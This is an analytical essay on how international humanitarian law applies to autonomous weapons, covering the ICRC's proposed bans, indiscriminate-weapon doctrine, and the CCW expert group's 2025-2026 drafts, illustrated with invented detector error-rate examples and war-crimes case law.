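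A broad target profile can amount to a decision to attack civilian objects. If a commander orders drones to destroy every bridge in a province, most of them will probably contribute nothing to the fighting that week. The International Law Association's study group on the conduct of hostilities, which the ICRC quotes, warned in 2017 that classifying objects wholesale would "negate the obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". Attacking one particular bridge because an armoured column is approaching may be lawful. But the commander has then chosen the target personally, and under the characterisation in the 2026 elements, a weapon that only carries out that choice may not be autonomous. The talks therefore tend to exclude the attacks on objects like bridges that are easiest to justify legally and cover those whose lawfulness is doubtful.

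### A known error rate

Suppose the profile is sound but the software is bad. A drone is meant to strike troop carriers, but trials in similar terrain have shown that three in ten vehicles it strikes are civilian lorries. A commander who has read the trial report releases enough drones to make twenty strikes. The commander wants to hit no lorries but expects to hit about six.

Whether this counts as targeting civilians depends partly on which law a court applies. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach, the most serious class of violation, to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but excludes negligence. The statute of the International Criminal Court refers to "intentionally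 directing" attacks against civilians, and lawyers generally read its rules on intent as excluding recklessness. The commander with the twenty strikes could plausibly be guilty under the Protocol but not guilty of the corresponding crime under the statute.

The ICRC classifies this sort of case as an indiscriminate attack. It says that activating a weapon against troop carriers is indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, or doesn't know what else might trigger them. This classification is better for most weapons with high error rates, since it doesn't require proof that the commander wanted to destroy civilian vehicles. It also keeps the first two categories distinct, whereas they would merge if every foreseeable mistake counted as targeting civilians.

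A system said to target military objects can be reclassified as one that targets civilians if its error rate is high enough. If nine in ten strikes hit civilian lorries and the commander keeps using the system for a month, the claim that it is targeting troop carriers becomes hard to believe. The Galić trial chamber accepted that indiscriminate attacks may qualify as direct attacks on civilians, and judges can infer the aim from the pattern of strikes. There is no agreed error rate at which they should do so, and a single figure would be misleading because error rates vary with the surroundings.

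### A ban on targeting people at all

Most of these difficulties arise because the machine has to tell one person from another. The ICRC proposes to avoid them by banning autonomous weapons that target people. Paragraph 35 bis of its August 2026 working paper, numbered to fit the July draft, would make it illegal "in all circumstances" to develop and use autonomous weapons that, by design or through the way people use them, are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons".

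This wording makes the difficult boundaries above much easier to apply, because nobody has to establish who was taking part in the fighting. A drone that fires at men of fighting age breaks the rule whether or not they are civilians, and so does one that fires only at uniformed soldiers. The closing words about profiles that "otherwise" represent people would presumably cover a drone that homes in on a particular person's face or phone, which a rule limited to presence, proximity and contact might not.

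The rule would not protect people from every autonomous weapon. A drone that recognises tanks could still destroy one with its crew inside, because its target profile represents the tank. A car full of fighters is a less clear case. A profile of the car's shape represents an object, but one that also requires four warm bodies inside looks much more like a profile of people. Drones designed to target motorcycles would often cause disputes.

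The ICRC's first reason for the ban is to protect fighters who are surrendering or wounded. The law already forbids attacking them, but it is not clear that the rule against attacking civilians covers them. In the 2005 Strugar judgment, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, a trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal counted soldiers who had laid down their arms as members of the civilian population. But in the 2008 Martić case, the tribunal's appeals chamber held that soldiers who are out of the fight are still not civilians. Under the Martić ruling, a robot that shoots surrendering soldiers does not break the rule against attacking civilians, though it breaks other rules.

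Recognising surrender is difficult partly because there is no single agreed way to surrender. According to research by the legal scholar Russell Buchan, cited by the ICRC, Belgium and France treat the white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. Movements are also ambiguous. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may produce much the same sensor data as one preparing to lift the rifle and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently from pain or crawl towards the enemy to find a medic. Soldiers who surrender or are wounded can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, long after the commander has switched the weapon on.

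The ICRC adds that, depending on the circumstances, using such weapons in swarms could violate the ban on denial of quarter, which means fighting in a way that leaves no survivors. Sending a thousand drones over a trench line, knowing that none of them can recognise a surrender, differs from using a single drone that fails to recognise one.

The ICRC's strongest argument is the one about surrender, though it partly depends on the limits of current technology. A future system might recognize gestures better than a frightened conscript does at night. The ICRC also argues that the law requires people to make these judgments themselves, an objection that better software would not resolve. A commander activating the weapon cannot judge whether a soldier will be surrendering three hours later.

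The ICRC's other two reasons concern use beyond the battlefield. It fears that police and security forces would use anti-personnel autonomous weapons once armies had them. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a stricter test than any in the laws of war. If a sensor detects a person climbing a border fence, that does not prove that shooting the person is necessary. The ICRC also warns that armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire or modify the weapons.

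A treaty would only partly address the reasonable fear that these weapons will proliferate. States that never build them cannot have them stolen or sell them to militias, but armed groups can still fit small drones with ordinary software for detecting people, and treaties do little to restrain such groups. According to the ICRC, mines claim far fewer victims than before the mine ban treaty, but they have not disappeared, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do.

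### Only military objectives "by nature"

The ICRC's companion proposal, numbered 36(b) bis in the July draft, would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The weapons could not be used against objects that qualify as military objectives only because of their use, purpose or location, like hotels housing troops, requisitioned buses and bridges on the enemy's route.

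The reasoning is that military equipment is more likely than a civilian object in military use to remain a military objective after a weapon is launched. A commander who sends a weapon after tanks at noon can be fairly sure that a tank it finds at four o'clock will still be a military objective, but a bus that carried soldiers at noon may be carrying commuters by then. Military equipment is also easier to tell apart from civilian equipment. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by a particular type of submarine with one that targets repurposed utility trucks. The first is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, while the second may find similar trucks full of people fleeing.

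An object that is military by nature is not always a lawful target. Destroying a captured tank in a museum car park, or a burnt-out one with children climbing on it, offers no definite military advantage. The ICRC accepts that the classification is less variable, but not fixed. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature also does not protect civilians near a real target, so the ICRC wants further limits on where and for how long these weapons operate, including confining them to places without civilians.

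The ICRC presents its proposal as restoring a provision from the chair's earlier drafts. But the December 2025 rule on "military objects" lacked the proposal's words "by nature", so a government could have argued that a requisitioned bus was a military object while it carried soldiers.

Each proposal also covers a gap in the other. Soldiers are lawful targets, and a lawyer might describe an enemy soldier as a military objective by nature, so the restriction on targets might not protect infantry without 35 bis. But 35 bis alone would allow weapons that target ordinary cars, provided the profile represented the car and not the driver.

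### Objections and replies

The expert group adopted neither addition. Most public resistance in 2026 was to new rules in general. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that some delegations at the March session opposed concepts that do not appear in existing humanitarian law, particularly human control. The United States proposed replacing human control with "good faith human judgement and care". Before the September adoption, Türkiye also opposed any move from the group's work towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript. A ban on targeting people would almost automatically fail on these grounds, because the law of armed conflict allows attacks on enemy soldiers.

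Pakistan replied in March that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century, not by whether their wording already appears in humanitarian law. Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" and wanted an instrument that added real value. The ICRC told delegates that the text should restate and clarify the law and also add specific measures for the problems these weapons raise. These are effective responses to the claim that a new rule is improper because it is new, but they do not show that this particular rule is a good one.

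An opponent of the prohibition can argue that soldiers are lawful targets, and that a drone firing only at people carrying rifles might kill fewer civilians than a mortar barrage on the same village. It also seems strange to let a machine kill five people inside a tank but not one soldier standing beside it. Armies that guard long borders with few troops also have a use for guns that can stop infantry without a person at every post.

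An autonomous drone should probably be compared with a piloted drone rather than a mortar. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may require an attacker to use another feasible weapon if it would let a person step in and reduce civilian harm. If a pilot could fly the same drone by radio, the autonomous version has to protect civilians better than the piloted one. The objection becomes somewhat stronger when the enemy jams the radio link, since the piloted drone may then be useless. In that case the ban creates a real military disadvantage, and its supporters have to argue that the disadvantage is justified.

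To the charge that it treats tanks and soldiers inconsistently, the ICRC replies that weapons law has long protected people more strictly than equipment. The 1997 treaty bans mines designed for people but not those designed for vehicles. States have also banned lasers designed to blind and the use against people of bullets that explode inside the body, but still allow lasers and explosive ammunition against equipment. These precedents show that the distinction is consistent with existing law, but the underlying problem remains, because a tank crew can also try to surrender to a machine that recognises only tanks.

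The mine ban is the closest precedent, and support for it has weakened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the treaty in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. Governments that want anti-personnel mines back are unlikely to give up a more selective weapon for the same job. The ICRC also argues that a ban would match current practice, in which armies use autonomous weapons mainly against objects, and would work best before anti-personnel versions exist. That argument weakens the longer a ban is delayed. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine, but does not specify whether they target people.

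Supporters have not made the ban a condition for starting negotiations. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters in August that bans were essential on the two "most unacceptable" categories of weapon, but that the ICRC was not seeking to prohibit all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). That month the ICRC also called the draft elements a sufficient basis for treaty talks even without 35 bis. Stop Killer Robots likewise urged states to begin with the existing text and take up anti-personnel systems during the negotiations.

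## Systems that are indiscriminate by nature

A weapon can be unlawful even if everyone who built and fired it wanted to hit only soldiers. The test comes from Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which defines indiscriminate attacks. Subparagraph (a) concerns the attacker's conduct and covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, such as a gunner spraying a village with an accurate machine gun. Subparagraphs (b) and (c) concern the weapon. An attack is indiscriminate under (b) if the weapon "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", and under (c) if the weapon's effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

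The customary version is Rule 71 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* quotes the rule's opening words, "the use of weapons which are by nature indiscriminate". It is slightly unclear how much of Article 51 the rule contains. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of the same study, bases Rule 71 on (b) alone, while the ICRC position paper on autonomous weapons includes (b) and (c).

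A lawyer could reasonably read paragraph 1 of the December 2025 draft, on "inherently indiscriminate" weapons, as covering (b) and paragraph 2, on effects, as covering (c).

The customary law study also acknowledges that the reasoning behind (c) "begs the question as to what those limitations are". States have applied (c) to weapons whose effects nobody can control in time or space. The study's example, from a US Air Force pamphlet, is biological weapons. An army could release a germ over a barracks and infect the soldiers it targeted, but it could not stop them from infecting people in the nearest town.

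### Directing a weapon that finds its own target

The ICRC's position is narrower than a literal reading of (b), which would ban every autonomous weapon because such a weapon always strikes something that nobody individually picked. The ICRC refers to weapons that people cannot "reliably" direct at military objectives, so the test is how well the weapon performs. On that reading, a commander can direct a drone at the radars in a valley without knowing which one it will hit, provided it reliably hits radars and every radar there is a lawful target.

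The ICRC divides this performance into four parts. The target profile has to fit the definition of a military objective, the sensor has to detect the features in the profile accurately, the software or fuse has to trigger the strike correctly, and the strike has to land where it should. A serious failure in any of these can be enough to make the weapon indiscriminate by nature.

Lawyers' standard example of a weapon that fails (b) is the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London, Antwerp and other cities in 1944 and 1945. Its crews could aim it at a large city but not at a particular dockyard or factory, and it often missed by several kilometres. The V-2 failed at the last of the ICRC's four parts, but a modern drone is more likely to fail at an earlier one, by mistaking a tractor for a rocket launcher and then hitting within a metre of its aiming point. A manufacturer's accuracy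 figures are therefore weak evidence that an autonomous weapon complies.

It can also be hard to decide what the weapon is. The adopted paragraph 25 covers weapons and technological components "operating together", and drops the earlier requirement that they be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that a military network may use one sensor to find a target, another node to validate it and a third to attack it, and that these may change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to tell in advance which combination is the weapon system. Sari is concerned with the scope of the definition, but the problem is worse for a rule about a weapon's nature, because a missile that relies on an accurate radar one day and a less accurate camera the next has no single error rate for a lawyer to judge.

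### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

An army can carry out an indiscriminate attack even with accurate weapons. The ICRC (2020) gives the example of area bombardment, in which an attacker treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target and bombards the whole area. More accurate weapons would not make this attack lawful, because the fault lies in the order to bombard the whole area.

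The two prohibitions require different evidence. A prosecutor who wants to show that an attack was indiscriminate has to establish where the weapon went, what was around it and usually what the commander knew. A test report might be enough to show that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, even if the weapon has never been used in war. But such a finding would apply to every army that owns the weapon, which helps explain why courts and governments have been slow to make one.

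Both prohibitions apply regardless of what else the attacker had available. The ICRC's 2020 paper describes them as "absolute and not subject to feasibility". The duty to take precautions, by contrast, requires only what is feasible. A poor army may therefore be able to argue that it could not afford better sensors, but it cannot use that argument to justify firing a weapon that nobody can direct at a target.

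### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The International Court of Justice (1996) considered the rule against indiscriminate weapons when the UN General Assembly asked it for an advisory opinion on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. The Court found no treaty that banned nuclear weapons in the way that conventions of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons, so it turned to the general principles of humanitarian law. One of these is that states must "never use weapons that are incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". The Court called such fundamental rules "intransgressible" and said they bind every state, including those that have not ratified the treaties that contain them.

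Taken literally, the Court's phrase would cover a rifle bullet, since the person aiming the rifle does all the distinguishing. It fits autonomous weapons more naturally, because their sensors and software do part of the distinguishing. The rule applies to these weapons even though they are new. The Court held that humanitarian law applies to weapons "of the past, those of the present and those of the future", and the December 2025 draft repeats those words.

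States disagreed about what the principle meant for nuclear weapons. Some argued that nobody can confine a nuclear weapon's blast, heat and radiation to military targets, so the weapons are illegal by nature. The United Kingdom replied that a low-yield weapon might cause comparatively few civilian casualties if a state used it against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. The Court endorsed neither view. It said that using nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with the law, but that it could not conclude with certainty that every use would be unlawful. It also left open whether a state could lawfully use them in the extreme case of defending its own survival.

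The test is evidently very hard to fail if the Court could not apply it conclusively to nuclear weapons. Someone defending a crude autonomous weapon can nearly always describe an empty stretch of sea or desert where it would harm no civilians. But the Court also observed that none of the states defending limited nuclear use had specified the circumstances that would justify it or addressed whether it would escalate. Likewise, a government that defends an autonomous weapon by citing a lawful use should have to describe that use and show that it is realistic.

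### The rockets fired at Zagreb

On 2 and 3 May 1995, during a Croatian offensive, forces of the self-proclaimed Republic of Serbian Krajina fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring 214. The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) charged the republic's president, Milan Martić, with ordering the attacks. The ICTY's *Rule 61 Decision* (1996) confirmed the charges. It noted that no formal provision banned cluster bombs, but cited Article 51(4)(b) among the rules that limited their use.

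The 2007 trial judgment describes the Orkan as an unguided rocket system. Each rocket fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, and each bomblet held 420 pellets that could kill at ten metres. One rocket's bomblets covered about two hectares. At the maximum range of 50 kilometres, a rocket could miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction, and the launchers were between 47 and 51 kilometres from the city. A circle of that radius covers about 314 hectares, so one rocket's bomblets would have fallen on less than 1% of the area where it might have landed.

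A military report listed the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport as targets for the first day. Of these, the Orkan rockets hit only the airport, where a single bomblet landed in a car park. The judges considered it irrelevant whether there were military targets in Zagreb, because the Orkan could have hit them only by luck.

The judges found the rocket incapable of hitting specific targets "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance". They also called it "an indiscriminate weapon", but their reasoning does not support so broad a conclusion. The Orkan is more accurate at shorter range, and its main military purpose is to attack soldiers and armoured vehicles. A battery firing from much closer at a tank column in open country might well comply with the law. The judgment is therefore a better precedent for assessing a weapon's use in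 particular circumstances than for declaring a weapon unlawful in all circumstances.

The ICTY appeals chamber upheld these findings in 2008. Martić had pointed out that his forces had another rocket system, the Luna, but the judges held that this was irrelevant to whether the Orkan was indiscriminate.

The trial judges also inferred from the rocket's inaccuracy that Martić had deliberately attacked civilians. Someone who fires a weapon into a city, knowing that it cannot hit a ministry there, cannot credibly claim to have been aiming at the ministry.

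In December 2007, the tribunal convicted Dragomir Milošević, Galić's successor in command at the siege of Sarajevo. His troops had used a cruder weapon, the modified air bomb, which was an aircraft bomb launched from the ground with rockets attached. They knew they could aim it only at a general area. This is closer to a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, because the inaccuracy came from its improvised design rather than from firing at the limit of its range.

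### Normal or expected use

Nearly every weapon has some lawful uses and some unlawful ones, so lawyers usually judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. The diplomats who negotiated Additional Protocol I took this approach to the legal review of new weapons, and did not expect a reviewer to foresee every possible misuse. The approach also stops a government from justifying a weapon by its far-fetched lawful uses. A V-2 fired at an armoured division spread across twenty kilometres of desert might have hit only soldiers, but Germany used it mainly against distant cities, so the possibility of a desert attack would not be a good reason to approve it.

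In the ICRC's demanding version of this test, people must be able to use an autonomous weapon lawfully "in all of the normal or expected circumstances". If an army expects to use a drone in both desert and market towns but can use it lawfully only in the desert, the drone is indiscriminate by nature under this version. A more permissive lawyer would ban a weapon only if it had no realistic lawful use, and would let the army keep the drone as long as it was not used in towns.

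The army could get around the ICRC's version by rewriting the manual so that the desert is the only expected setting. That would be an acceptable result, because the restriction would be in writing and a commander who sent the drone into a town could not call it normal use. But the manual has to reflect how the army actually expects to use the drone. If the manual permits only desert use and the army buys ten thousand of the drones in the middle of an urban war, a reviewer should give more weight to the purchase than to the manual.

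Normal use also includes an enemy trying to fool the weapon, so a detector that fails when someone parks a bus under a camouflage net does not work well in the expected circumstances. The ICRC notes that hacking, false signals, decoys and unforeseen interactions with other systems make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Section IV of the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft calls on states to review whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer who finds that the law would prohibit its use only in some circumstances can approve the weapon with restrictions, which is probably the right outcome for most borderline systems.

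### One detector in two places

An invented example shows how much the setting matters. A drone strikes every vehicle its detector flags, which is 90% of the military vehicles it passes and 1% of the civilian ones. For simplicity, the drone passes each vehicle once and these rates are the same everywhere, though a real detector's rates would vary.

| Setting | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
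|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road near the front | 50 | 50 | 45 | 0.5 | About 99% |
| Busy town | 10 | 5,000 | 9 | 50 | About 15% |

On the road near the front, the drone would strike an average of 45 military vehicles per mission and mistakenly strike one civilian vehicle every two missions. In the town, it would strike an average of nine military vehicles and 50 civilian ones per mission. The detector mistakes one in a hundred civilian vehicles for a military one in both places, but the town has 5,000 civilian vehicles.

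If there are *R* civilian vehicles for every military one, the share of flags that are correct is 1 / (1 + *R*/90), where 90 is the ratio of the two detection rates. That share is 90% with ten civilian vehicles for each military one, 50% with ninety, and about 15% with five hundred, the ratio in the town.

Better software could solve the problem in principle, but for 99% of the flags in the town to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 55,000, instead of one in a hundred. A cap on the number of strikes would reduce the damage without making each strike more reliable. If the drone could strike only three of the vehicles it flagged, chosen at random, the chance that all three were civilian would be about 60%.

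Lawyers could disagree about whether this drone is indiscriminate. Article 51 describes indiscriminate attacks as of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians "without distinction". The manufacturer's lawyer would say that the detector does distinguish, because it is ninety times more likely to flag a given military vehicle than a given civilian one, both in the town and at the front. A lawyer for the town would reply that fifty of the fifty-nine vehicles destroyed were civilian.

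Both are right, one about the weapon and the other about its use. The ninety-to-one ratio is a property of the weapon, and it is a good reason not to call the drone indiscriminate by nature. The fifty destroyed vehicles result from using the drone in that town, and a commander who knew the figures and released it there would be carrying out an indiscriminate attack. The main exception is a drone that the army bought for use in towns, which would also be indiscriminate by nature under the ICRC's version of the test.

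### A nearly empty category

If a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only when it cannot be used lawfully anywhere, few autonomous weapons will qualify. Even a drone that attacks every vehicle it detects makes no unlawful strikes where there are no civilians. The only weapons that would certainly qualify are those that people cannot confine to such a place. Japan's balloon bombs of 1944 and 1945 come close. The Japanese army released about 9,000 of them to drift across the Pacific to North America and could not choose what they would hit. An autonomous equivalent would be a drone that could fly anywhere and could not be recalled, which few armies would want because of the risk to themselves.

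The history of landmines supports this pessimistic view. The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and an anti-personnel mine explodes whether a soldier or a child triggers it. Yet governments did not generally treat mines as already banned under the rule against indiscriminate weapons. They first restricted how armies could use them, for example by requiring fences and warning signs around some minefields, and many then agreed to a full ban in 1997. Some treaties only confirm what is already illegal, but several large military powers stayed out of this one and continued to regard mines as lawful.

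Supporters of the prohibition can reply that it still covers the worst designs. One candidate the ICRC names is a system so opaque that its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. The ICRC compares using such a system to firing blind. It worries even more when machine learning lets the system change how it works after an attack has begun, and so apply force in ways its user did not foresee. It also has doubts about complex swarms, whose members may together behave in ways that nobody designed. It concludes that such systems would "likely be indiscriminate by nature".

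This argument is persuasive for systems that nobody can predict, but less persuasive for those that people can predict but not explain. Engineers often cannot say why an image classifier labels one picture a tank and another a tractor. But if the classifier had been right in almost all of many thousands of realistic trials, a commander could use it against tanks with some confidence. The ICRC's objection to swarms, that a commander could know their behaviour only as a set of probabilities, has a similar weakness, because the same is true of where a shell will land. The probabilities need to be known and narrow enough, and for a swarm whose members react to one another and to the enemy, they may well not be.

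A nearly empty category can also be a sign that a ban is working. The ban on blinding lasers, which the ICRC cites as a success, came before the weapons were in wide use. If engineers abandon a hopelessly inaccurate detector because a lawyer calls it inherently indiscriminate, the rule has protected people even though no court will hear of it. But the laser ban is easier for engineers to apply, because the term "inherently indiscriminate" doesn't specify whether wrongly flagging 1% of civilian vehicles is acceptable. Unless states add figures or examples, the prohibition will probably stop only obviously bad designs.

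### Weapons "otherwise incapable" of lawful use

The closing words of paragraph 1 in the December 2025 draft are a residual clause covering weapons that strike the right targets and do not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering, but always break some other rule. For example, a drone might get past air defences by broadcasting the identification signal of a medical aircraft, which its operators cannot switch off. Even if it destroyed only tanks, every flight would misuse a protected signal. The clause would also cover a weapon that always caused widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, at least for parties to Additional Protocol I, which prohibits such weapons.

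A combination of faults is harder to assess. A drone might have a camera that works only under bright lights and a warhead that destroys everything within 300 metres. The camera would be acceptable with a small warhead, and the warhead might be acceptable at sea. With both, the drone would be useful mainly in lit city streets, where the harm to civilians would almost always be excessive. The residual clause seems to be meant for weapons like this, but a defender of the drone could still cite a floodlit air base in the desert as a lawful target. Because "incapable" is a strict word, hypothetical lawful uses are as much a difficulty for this clause as for the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

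The clause adds no new prohibition, because the rest of the law already prohibits using a weapon that nobody can use lawfully. It would have had more practical effect alongside paragraph 4's limits on making and transferring such weapons, which let states keep only the minimum number needed for training and countermeasures.

The word "otherwise" in the clause may even weaken the ban on indiscriminate weapons, because it implies that the weapons listed before it are also incapable of lawful use. A government could therefore argue that a weapon with a single lawful use, however unlikely, is not "inherently indiscriminate" under paragraph 1. That reading would rule out the ICRC's stricter one and leave almost no weapons in the category. The drafters could prevent this by stating that the whole paragraph applies to a weapon's normal or expected use.

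## Systems whose effects cannot be predicted or controlled

The ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons would cover few autonomous weapons, because nearly all have some lawful use, but the third proposed ban can apply to a weapon with many lawful uses. Paragraph 2 of the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The draft doesn't specify which effects count, who has to anticipate them, when, or how precisely.

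### Which effects

Engineers can measure a warhead's effects before it is used by setting off a few dozen on a test range and recording how far the fragments fly. The result depends on the explosive, the casing and the fuse, so it hardly changes between warheads. But what an autonomous drone will strike depends on things nobody can measure at the range, such as where the enemy hides its vehicles and whether a farmer has parked under the same trees. A manufacturer may know that a warhead kills within fifteen metres, but not whether a petrol station will be that close to the vehicle it hits.

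The words "in attack" support reading "effects" in paragraph 2 as the harm that results from the warhead and its surroundings together. On that reading, people have to foresee the kinds of object the weapon may strike, the area and hours in which it may strike them, and the harm likely around each of them. If "effects" covered only what the warhead does, the paragraph would hardly matter for autonomous weapons, most of which carry ordinary explosives. A stricter reading, under which people had to foresee the identity of each object struck, would ban every autonomous weapon, because a weapon whose users have picked the specific target doesn't count as autonomous.

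Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and strike a rocket launcher somewhere along twelve kilometres of road. The first eleven kilometres run through empty fields, and the last passes a hospital. The commander can't know where the drone will find the launcher, but knows that a strike on the last kilometre might kill patients and can end the search area before it. Without a map of what lies beside the road, the commander couldn't make that decision, even if engineers had measured the warhead's effects precisely.

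### Who has to foresee them

Paragraph 7B of the draft, on human judgement and control, refers to effects that "those responsible for their use" can anticipate and control. That wording suggests the commander or the operator rather than the designer, although the designer knows how the detector performed in trials. The commander knows the district and the purpose of the mission, and the operator can see what is in front of the drone if there is a live video link.

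Suppose a trial report shows that a drone's detector mistakes snow-covered tractors for armoured vehicles, but only the manufacturer has read it. After snow falls, a commander launches the drone over farmland. The manufacturer could have anticipated the result, but nobody involved in the decision could. Paragraph 2, read alone, might allow this attack, because the effects were foreseeable in principle. If 7B is used to interpret paragraph 2, the attack fails the test. That is the better outcome, because the report can't protect farmers if the people deciding on the attack haven't read it. To prevent such cases, Section IV of the draft calls for states to test the weapons and to train and instruct commanders and operators.

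The United States has resisted a general duty to understand these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, its delegate said there should be no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because humanitarian law contains no such norm. The delegation proposed tying the requirement to the rules on attacks. That change would make little difference in the snow example, since a commander who doesn't know what the detector confuses can do little to verify its targets.

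### When

A forecast of a weapon's effects that is sound at launch can be wrong by the time of the strike. The ICRC treats activation as the start of the attack, so in its view the commander needs the forecast by then. One of the main disputes at the September session was whether people also have to update the forecast after activation.

The chair's suggested text let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use would be lawful. Norway objected that this seemed to make a decision before activation sufficient, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate said such a decision may be sufficient in some cases, but the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires reassessment as circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could meet the condition by making a forecast in good faith,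 regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel worried instead that the wording might require a human decision for each use.

Human Rights Watch has taken a stricter position than Norway. At an online consultation in May 2025, it argued that people should exercise control at the time of attack, "not long before", because the person using the weapon has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in a specific attack while conditions are changing quickly (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*). This requirement would rule out most long missions without a radio link. Norway's position fits existing law more closely because it requires a new judgment only when circumstances call for one.

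How long a commander's forecast stays reliable depends on the place. A radar picture of shipping in mid-ocean may be good for an hour, but a picture of the street outside a school may be out of date in two minutes. The forecast will usually still hold when a missile arrives after a ninety-second flight. It usually won't hold for a drone that loiters over a town for six hours, unless somebody keeps watching and can act on what they see.

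### How exact the forecast has to be

None of the main participants in this dispute asked for certainty. Türkiye told the September session that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", "reasonably" or "sufficiently". According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan, one of the strongest defenders of predictability, replied that it was "not seeking absolute predictability" and would consider qualifiers. They were discussing the separate paragraph on understanding the weapon, which the chair had already changed to require predictable effects as well as predictable operation.

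Switzerland asked how a state could comply with humanitarian law, for example by assessing collateral damage, if it couldn't predict a system's effects. The question suggests that a forecast is precise enough if every likely outcome leads to the same judgment about whether the attack is lawful. If a commander expects a strike on an ammunition dump to kill between zero and three civilians, and three deaths would not be excessive, the commander doesn't need a finer estimate. If the range is zero to eighty, and eighty would be excessive, the commander doesn't yet know enough to attack.

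The law refers to "expected" harm, so a remote chance of eighty deaths might not make the attack unlawful. But the commander has to know that the chance is remote. A commander who can't tell whether eighty deaths are likely or nearly impossible has no expectation to compare with the military advantage.

### The two readings of "predict or control"

A ban on weapons whose effects people cannot "predict or control" could be read widely, to cover any weapon for which people lack at least one of these abilities, or narrowly, to cover only weapons for which they lack both.

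Three invented weapons show how much depends on this. In the table, "control" means being able to stop the weapon after launch.

| Weapon and setting | Can people predict its effects? | Can they stop it after launch? | Wide reading | Narrow reading | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile that seeks warships in an empty stretch of sea and cannot be recalled | Yes | No | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
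| Drone with an erratic detector over a town, with an operator who can abort strikes | No | Yes | Banned | Allowed | Depends on whether the operator can catch the errors in time |
| Swarm that adapts to its surroundings over a town, with no radio link | No | No | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The missile shows that the wide reading can ban too much. If control means being able to stop a weapon after launch, the wide reading would also ban every artillery shell. The missile would be allowed if control also includes limits that people set beforehand, such as the boundaries of the search area. The width of the ban therefore depends on the meaning of "control" as much as on the word "or". The narrow reading is too lenient, because it would allow almost any weapon whose manufacturer added an abort button, even one that the operator had no time to press.

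Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that at a meeting for observers in January 2026, one delegation wanted two separate bans, one on systems that don't allow meaningful human control and one on unpredictable systems. Other participants complained that the December draft no longer included earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

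"Anticipated and limited" is best read as requiring both abilities, but limiting a weapon often makes its effects easier to anticipate. A commander who can't predict what a drone would do across a whole province may know fairly well the worst it could do inside a walled depot. But people can foresee harm that they can't limit. If a drone drops incendiary bombs beside a dry forest, the commander may correctly expect the fire to reach the next village and have no way to stop it. That attack would fail the December test even though the commander anticipated its effects.

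### Lawful on one day and banned on the next

The December test depends on the circumstances of use, so the same weapon can be lawful at one time and prohibited at another. For example, an army might lawfully release a drone over an evacuated valley on Monday. On Thursday, families return to collect their belongings in lorries that the drone's detector often mistakes for military ones. The commander can no longer limit the drone's effects as the law requires, so using it there is prohibited. Its use may become lawful again if the families leave.

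Ireland told the May 2025 consultation that the relevant circumstances include how many civilians are present, how hard the targets are to distinguish and how predictably the system behaves. According to Varella, systems on the open sea might need less direct control than those in towns. This flexibility suits a rule about attacks, but it means that nobody can use paragraph 2 to draw up a list of banned weapons, or check whether an owner is complying by counting the drones in a warehouse.

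At the same consultation, Human Rights Watch objected to the idea that autonomous weapons are safe enough if armies keep them away from populated areas. It argued that weapons tend to proliferate or be misused once they exist, and that the level of human control should determine whether a setting is appropriate, "not the other way around". This is a good reason not to rely on paragraph 2 alone, but a weaker reason to reject the paragraph, because whether a soldier can lawfully fire a rifle also depends on where the soldier aims it.

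### Limits in place of prediction

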